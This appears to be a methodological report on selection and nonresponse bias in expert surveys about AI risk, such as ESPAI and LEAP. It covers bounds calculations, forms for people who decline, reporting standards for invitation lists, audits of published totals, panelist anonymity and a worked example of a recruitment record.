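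Region had the clearest relationship with forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question and whose region is known. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, their share of the invitation list would have been about 46%. That seven-point shortfall, multiplied by 11 years, would make the forecast date about ten months too late. This estimate is rough because the 84% refers to people in Asia, and some of those who studied there now work elsewhere. But a ten-month shift is tiny compared with the disagreement among respondents, which spans decades.

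The failure to find other relationships is not strong evidence that none exist. When Grace and colleagues tested citations and time in the field against the expected date, they divided the respondents into four groups of 36 to 65 people, which could easily be too small to reveal a difference of several years. People who had worked in their field for at least 20 years were also somewhat less worried, with 48% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

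According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents in the survey's 2016 round had spent less time in the field and had lower citation scores than other invitees, and both traits were associated with more optimistic views about when human-level AI would arrive. Highly cited people were similarly underrepresented in the 2023 round, but there was no significant link between citations and the dates respondents predicted. Organisers therefore need to repeat the comparison in every round.

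Interest in the subject is harder to check than seniority, because nobody can look it up for the people who didn't answer. But only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how much their overrepresentation could bias the average. If such people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up 5.4% of the invitation list. The median probability of extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought more about the question and 5% among those who had thought less. If the averages also differed by four percentage points, the overrepresentation would raise the survey's average by only 0.2 percentage points.

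But people can be worried about AI without having thought about it much, and worry itself might prompt them to answer. Grace and colleagues also point out that the link between thought and worry is ambiguous, since thinking about AI may improve people's judgment, or people may think about it because they are already worried.

Bias can also arise within the questionnaire if people skip questions they find absurd. This could hardly have mattered in 2023, when, on average, 96% of the people who saw an opinion question answered it. Even the question people skipped most often, about when the work of AI researchers would be fully automatable, had a 90% response rate. Respondents couldn't skip the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

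This kind of bias could have had a larger effect in 2022, when only 559 of 738 respondents gave a usable answer about long-run effects, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% between the two rounds. Worried people may have been more likely than others to persist to that question in 2022. But the organisers also added four venues in 2023, and a year of rapid AI progress had passed, so a change in opinion or in the mix of respondents could explain the fall equally well.

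### Comparisons with a similar survey

Another way to look for bias is to compare results from different teams surveying similar populations. The 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Zhang and colleagues had a 20% response rate. Grace and colleagues report that its median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The response rates were too close to explain the difference, but the two teams might have attracted different kinds of people. Estimates might also have dipped between 2016 and 2022, although that seems less likely.

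Both the 2016 round of ESPAI and the survey by Zhang and colleagues included demographic data. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have used such data to split results by group but not to reweight them. Zhang and colleagues also matched some respondents to their own 2016 answers. Comparing the same people's answers shows how individuals changed their minds, unaffected by changes in who responded. It can't show what non-respondents think, and people who answer two surveys are presumably even more willing to take part than those who answer one.

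### How strong the selection would have to be

An organiser can calculate the two extreme cases without assuming anything about non-respondents. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 15% of the people with working addresses responded, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction-level outcomes. If no non-respondent would have given such an answer, the share among all invitees is 0.15 × 0.38, or about 6%. If every non-respondent would have, it is 6% plus the other 85%, or 91%.

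The distance between the bounds always equals the share of people who didn't respond, so a larger survey with the same response rate gives bounds just as wide. Both extremes are implausible. If the share among non-respondents was between half and one and a half times the share among respondents (19% to 57%), the figure for all invitees lies between 22% and 54%. This range is more useful, but it depends on an assumption that readers could reject.

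The disagreement about ESPAI is therefore mostly over how strongly worry affects response. A sceptic can argue that people who fear AI are more eager to answer questions about its future. Grace and colleagues can reply that their invitation was vague and that they offered payment, so invitees' opinions had little effect on whether they responded. The next table shows what each position implies. It counts people as worried if they give at least a 10% chance, and holds the overall response rate at 15% and the share of respondents who are worried at 38%.

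| Worried people's response rate relative to others' | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | Share of all invitees who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 21% | 55% |
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| Twice | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Three times | 34% | 11% | 17% |
| Five times | 52% | 10% | 11% |
| Ten times | 99% | 10% | 6% |

If only one invitee in ten was worried, more than half of all the worried researchers must have answered an email from strangers about "the future of AI progress", which seems very unlikely. It is much easier to believe that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others. LEAP's figure of 2.4 for people with effective altruism ties is a rough guide, and would put the true share of worried researchers among ESPAI's invitees at about 20%. But those ties include working on AI safety, so they probably affect response more than an opinion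 does, and LEAP's invitees were asked for a year of surveys rather than a quarter of an hour.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because some worried researchers may not want to help with this kind of research or may find the subject upsetting. If worried researchers were half as likely to respond as others, their true share would be 55%.

This uncertainty matters more for some claims than for others. AI Impacts uses the survey to refute the idea that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that conclusion holds in every row of the table. Grace and colleagues also conclude that a majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk, because 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be just below half. Grace and colleagues cite similar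 results across several rounds and question wordings as support, but the same kind of selection could affect all of them.

### Panels of 20

These methods work poorly for small panels. If 14% of the people on a list have ties to effective altruism and everyone is equally likely to accept, a panel of 20 will have about three such members on average, but about one panel in twenty will have six or more by chance. An organiser who finds six can't tell whether people with these ties were keener to join or whether it was luck.

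A single refusal can also remove a whole speciality. Suppose an organiser invites 40 people to fill 20 places, half of them accept, and only one of the 40 is a virologist. There is an even chance that the panel has no virologist. With two virologists on the list, the chance is about one in four. Weighting can't correct for this, because the panel has no virologist to weight. Even if one of two virologists accepts, doubling that person's weight counts the same opinion twice and doesn't recover the missing one.

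The formula for the bias also assumes that each person's answer stays the same whoever else takes part. This is reasonable for ESPAI, whose respondents answer alone, but not for a panel whose members discuss and revise their estimates. If the virologist would have led ten others to lower their estimates by explaining why a step in the attack usually fails, the refusal removes the virologist's estimate and leaves the other ten higher than they would have been.

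Organisers of small panels therefore need to learn something from the people who decline. A form with two questions is short enough that some will fill it in:

- Why are you declining? (no time, not my field, my employer doesn't allow it, I disagree with the premise or the method, another reason)
- Roughly what probability would you give to the main outcome? (below 1%, 1% to just under 10%, 10% to 50%, above 50%)

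The reasons people give for declining help show whether refusals are related to opinion. Refusals are less worrying if nearly everyone lacks time than if a third reject the premise. The reasons also help the organiser decide what to do next. If a biologist declines because they consider the question outside their field, the list may contain a mistake. The organiser should look for someone at a different kind of institution if the biologist's employer forbids taking part.

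The rough probability narrows the worst-case bounds. Suppose an organiser invites 60 people, 20 join, and 10 of the 20 give the outcome at least a 10% chance. Without the form, the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 10/60 to 50/60, or 17% to 83%. If 15 of the other 40 fill in the form and three choose 10% or more, the range shrinks to between 13/60 and 38/60, or 22% to 63%. If the 25 who don't fill it in resemble those 15, five of them would also choose 10% or more. The best estimate for the whole list would then be 18/60, or 30%, well below the panel's 50%.

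That estimate is uncertain, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of roughly 4% to 48%. People who fill in a form may also be closer in outlook to the panelists than people who ignore every message. The form may also get few replies, as happened when AI Impacts asked people who had declined ESPAI for their reasons. The organiser of a small panel will probably get a higher response rate, because they can write to each person individually.

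When panelists accept, they should answer the same rough question as decliners, before reading any briefing or hearing anyone else's view. Otherwise, the organiser would be comparing a decliner's ten-second guess with an estimate a panelist reached after weeks of work, and some of the difference would come from the work. If panelists and decliners start with similar answers, a later change in the panel's estimate probably reflects what its members learned.

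## Recording and publishing the invitation list

Only the organisers know whom they invited, who refused and why. Readers can't check a panel's coverage or nonresponse unless the organisers record and publish those facts. Keeping the record is easiest during recruitment, since few people remember six months later which colleague suggested a name.

An outsider who wants to judge a panel needs:

- the eligibility rule, who applied it, and when they fixed it
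- every source of names, with the date on which the organisers copied names from it
- the number of people from each source at every step, from names collected to panelists
- how many people appeared in more than one source
- exclusions and the reasons for them, before and after invitation
- how many people gave referrals, and the most names that any one person gave
- how many invitees and panelists were replacements
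- refusals with reasons, counted separately from people who never replied
- departures from the plan, including mistakes.

The date of a database search is easy to overlook, but the search is hard to repeat without it because databases change. Murphy and colleagues cite OpenAlex as accessed on 20 October 2025, four months after LEAP began, so they must have drawn the initial names from it earlier.

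A single total also doesn't show how many people came from each source. Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) began an expert survey with a list of 304 people found through mailing lists, professional networks, publications and referrals. A list of that size could include 250 authors or 250 of the organisers' contacts, and the two versions would probably produce different panels.

### What reporting standards ask for

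The closest standards come from health research and opinion polling. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo et al., 2024) provides a 35-item checklist for studies in which a group works towards agreement. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano et al., 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a 38-item guideline for Delphi studies.

| Part of the record | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
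|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | "Explain the criteria for panelist inclusion" | Selection criteria for the experts |
| How organisers found people | Methods and places of communication or advertising | "Information about recruiting and any subsequent recruiting of experts" |
| Number invited | Yes | Yes, for each round |
| Counts by source, and overlaps | No | No |
| Referrals | Whether panelists could suggest others | Not specifically |
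| Replacements | Only as a departure from the plan | As subsequent recruiting |
| Refusals with reasons | No, only the response rate | No |
| Departures from the plan | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons |
| Anonymity | "Explain where and to whom it was applied" | No |

A study can therefore satisfy either standard without showing which source supplied its panelists. When developing ACCORD, for example, Gattrell and colleagues found candidates through author lists, a newsletter, a professional meeting and their own contacts, but they reported their 133 invitations only as a total.

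DELPHISTAR nearly included an item on how organisers handle refusals and dropouts. Niederberger and colleagues asked Delphi specialists to rate possible items, and each item needed support from 75% of them. In the last round, 41 of 56 people (73%) supported this item, one vote short. Niederberger and colleagues still report their own invitations clearly. They took 863 authors from one database and 228 from another, removed 19 duplicates, and invited the remaining 1,072. Of the emails they sent, 934 were delivered, and 91 people completed the first round.

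An older guideline, CREDES, comes from palliative care. Niederberger and colleagues say it did not fundamentally improve reporting, possibly because it was written for one field. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, no guideline for Delphi studies is widely adopted yet.

Organisers of AI panels would follow these standards voluntarily. Gattrell and colleagues say they didn't intend ACCORD for research outside health, although the later *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests it may also help in the social sciences. LEAP isn't a consensus study, because its panelists forecast separately and don't try to agree.

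The *Disclosure Standards* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) suit such surveys better. Under these standards, researchers give the "decision rules used to define the population", describe how they recruited people, and state whether they drew a probability sample. Organisers of an expert panel usually need to make that last statement for each source, because they may take everyone from one list and a random selection from another.

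AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* also tells members of its transparency programme to disclose whether the sampling frame misses any of the people it should cover and, if possible, to estimate how many. Murphy and colleagues report that Crunchbase, one of LEAP's industry sources, was meant to cover the 30 best-funded AI companies but had no staff contact details for 10 of them.

Organisers should also say whether their response rate is a percentage of the people invited or of those who agreed to join. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* points out that the rates survey panels report often cover only people who had already joined. In the ACCORD panel, 58 people completed the first round, which was 81% of the 72 who agreed to join but only 44% of the 133 invited. Gattrell and colleagues publish all three numbers, so readers can calculate either rate.

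### Two detailed records and their mistakes

LEAP and the economic-effects study both describe their sources in much more detail than these standards require, enough that an outsider could repeat much of either procedure. LEAP gives the search terms or ranking used to build each list, says which names were added later, and states whether each source counted towards the weighting targets. The economic-effects study gives eligibility criteria and a target size for each group, and describes the first and second rounds of invitations separately.

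But neither record lets readers trace everyone from source to panel. Karger and colleagues count several pools before removing duplicates, such as 481 people from economics events and 636 from leading institutions. Someone who worked at one of those institutions and spoke at an event would be in both counts. For institutions with more than 100 staff, they also report taking the "first/random 100". Those are different rules, since the first 100 names on a staff page might be the most senior people.

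Karger and colleagues invited the ten highest-ranked authors on the economics of AI, then skipped every third person after that because another project was inviting those people. This is a sensible way to avoid sending experts two requests, and it should do little harm to the sample. But without the explanation, a reader who tried to reconstruct the list would not know why nearly a third of it was missing.

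The clerical errors that both teams admit probably did little harm. LEAP invited 57 economists instead of 50. If the extra seven accepted at the same rate as the others, they added less than one panelist on average. The economic-effects study sampled up to 65 people from an AI company instead of 50, but only about 1% of its industry invitations produced a panelist, so the extra 15 probably added nobody.

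Readers can dismiss these errors because the organisers gave both the intended and actual numbers. A fuller disclosure would also say how many of the extra invitees took part and whether the results change without them. For the company error, the organisers don't give the total number of extra invitees across all companies.

The early AI screening in the economic-effects study could have done more damage than clerical errors, but Karger and colleagues do not estimate how many eligible economists it rejected. Clerical errors are the easiest to report because the correct number is known, so a list of them may leave out the mistakes that matter most.

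### An audit of LEAP's totals

Murphy and colleagues publish one table that sorts participants by the kind of list they came from and another that sorts the whole panel by profession. Both count people who completed at least one survey, but the totals differ.

| Expert type | Table of lists | Table of panelists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 61 | 76 | 15 |
| Economics | 66 | 68 | 2 |
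| Industry | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Policy | 96 | 119 | 23 |
| Total | 280 | 339 | 59 |

The report on LEAP doesn't explain the missing 59 people. They aren't the 60 superforecasters, because neither table includes superforecasters. The organisers also moved some people between professions after learning their current employer, but that can't explain the gap, because it leaves the total unchanged and all four groups are larger in the second table.

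The figure of 280 also doesn't appear to be the count for a single survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 experts for the second survey, and responses had fallen by 23% since the first. That implies about 360 experts in the first survey, more than the 339 who supposedly completed at least one survey. Perhaps the wave report counts people who answered only some of the questions.

Referrals remain the likeliest explanation, but that is only a guess, and one extra row in the table would have settled it.

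Murphy and colleagues say that the table of lists classifies people by how the organisers found them, but it may use their current jobs instead. A footnote gives the professions' shares "after reassignment" as 22% computer science, 24% economics, 20% industry and 34% policy, which match the 280 people in the table, not the 339 panelists. If the table does use current jobs, participation rates calculated from it, such as 3.5% for industry, are only approximate.

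Some of the invitation counts are also inconsistent. The first-round sources for industry add up to 579 names, but the table gives 561. For economics they add up to 383, but the table gives 391. Duplicates could explain the lower industry total, and honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists could explain the higher economics total. Murphy and colleagues say that some honorees were already on other lists but not how many, so readers can't check these explanations.

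These gaps don't show that LEAP's forecasts are wrong. Most panels publish too little for anyone to find gaps like these, so it would be unfair to trust LEAP less because its organisers disclosed more.

Checking totals takes only a few minutes and can reveal discrepancies in other studies too. *Sample characteristics*, which documents an expert survey in five countries, lists 200 people in the United States sample, but the outcomes for that country add up to 208. The published response rate of 23.6% is 49 responses divided by 208, not 200. The eight extra people might be late additions. Organisers should give replacements their own row to make such additions clear.

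### Publishing a record without exposing people

Experts may agree to take part only if nobody can connect them with their answers. Niederberger and colleagues say Delphi studies publish participants' names only in exceptional cases. Some of the specialists they surveyed thought names would help readers understand the judgments, while others asked whether the right people would still take part if they were named.

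Organisers can keep panelists anonymous and still publish the eligibility rule, the sources and the counts at each step. If the source is public, the rule may reveal who was invited. For example, LEAP invited everyone on the published list of a panel of prominent US economists, but readers don't know which of them answered.

The danger is that results for small groups can reveal individual answers. The final sample of the economic-effects study contained two well-known economists. If organisers published an average forecast of 3% for two such people, one who had answered 2% would know that the other had answered 4%. Recalculating results without one person can also reveal that person's answer. Suppose 30 panelists give an average risk of 7%, and the average is 6.5% without someone who was invited by mistake. That person must have answered 30 × 7 − 29 × 6.5, or 21.5%. The organisers could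 instead report that the median changed by less than one percentage point.

Combinations of traits can also identify people. In LEAP's weighting targets, 5% of experts are 65 or older, 14% live in Asia and 18% work at a top AI lab. If these traits were unrelated, a panel of 339 would on average include fewer than one person with all three. Anyone with all three would be easy to recognise in a public file that listed traits beside each forecast.

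Organisers can merge small groups or publish answers without the panelists' traits. If a table hides one small number but still shows the total, readers can work out the number by subtraction. Murphy and colleagues use a good compromise for policy experts. They name 17 organisations that together employ 75 of the panelists, but don't say how many work at each.

Organisers can still name panelists who want recognition. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming experts who consent, and suggests listing their qualifications in an attachment. Organisers should ask for this consent separately from consent to take part, and list the names alphabetically without sources or dates of joining. They should also check that the list, combined with the published results, doesn't reveal anyone's answers. For example, if the list includes only one virologist, a separate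 result for virologists reveals that person's answer. Organisers shouldn't name people who declined the invitation, since they haven't agreed to be named.

When organisers can't publish the names, someone outside the team can check them. A university ethics office or a data archive could receive the invitation list before the first email goes out and the outcomes after recruitment closes. Without needing to see any forecasts, it could confirm that the counts add up, check that a random sample of panelists met the eligibility rule, and publish a short statement.

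Few people on the team need both the names and the answers. Gattrell and colleagues restricted the full list of ACCORD panelists to the committee members who ran the survey, and their survey platform replaced names with codes. Organisers of a one-off study can delete the key that connects codes to names once they have finished weighting and payments. LEAP can't do this soon, because it plans to survey the same people for at least three years and pays prizes for accuracy. Its organisers therefore need to tell panelists how long they will keep the key, which fits the principle in AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) that researchers should tell participants honestly how they will use identifying data.

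### A model record

Suppose an organiser recruits 30 people to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Candidates need either two years of work or two publications on the security of AI systems. Two staff members set this rule on 5 January and applied it without seeing who had suggested each candidate.

The names come from three sources. On 12 January, the organiser copied author names from relevant papers in the previous year's proceedings of three conferences. Twelve nominators with different employers sent names by 30 January, and panelists made referrals by 20 March. Anyone found through more than one source counts only under the earliest.

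| Step | Author list | Nominations | Referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names collected | 400 | 66 | 24 | 490 |
| Already in an earlier source | 0 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Ineligible | 218 | 13 | 4 | 235 |
| No address found | 22 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| **Available to invite** | **160** | **40** | **14** | **214** |
| Never invited | 40 | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| Invited initially | 80 | 30 | 14 | 124 |
| Invited as replacements | 40 | 6 | 0 | 46 |
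| **All invited** | **120** | **36** | **14** | **170** |
| Email bounced | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| No reply | 84 | 13 | 5 | 102 |
| Declined | 16 | 9 | 3 | 28 |
| **Accepted** | **14** | **13** | **6** | **33** |
| Found ineligible after accepting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Withdrew before answering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Panelists** | **12** | **12** | **6** | **30** |
| Answered the final round | 11 | 11 | 6 | 28 |

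Each column reconciles from top to bottom, and each row adds up to its total. The overall response rate is 30 out of 170, or 18%, but it ranges from 10% for the author list to 43% for referrals. People on the author list received 71% of the invitations but made up only 40% of the panel. Readers worried about the organiser's network can see that more than half of the panelists came through a recommendation.

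Nine panelists supplied the 24 referrals, and none gave more than four names. Replacements came from reserve lists in a fixed random order, and six of them became panelists. Of the 28 people who declined, 14 had no time, five disagreed with the premise or the method, and nine gave another reason or none. The organiser combines those nine because only two cited their employer's rules, and a colleague might guess who those two were if they were listed separately.

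The organiser had planned to invite 30 replacements from the author list but invited 40 because of a sorting error. One of the ten extra people joined the panel. Removing that person changes the median estimate by less than one percentage point.
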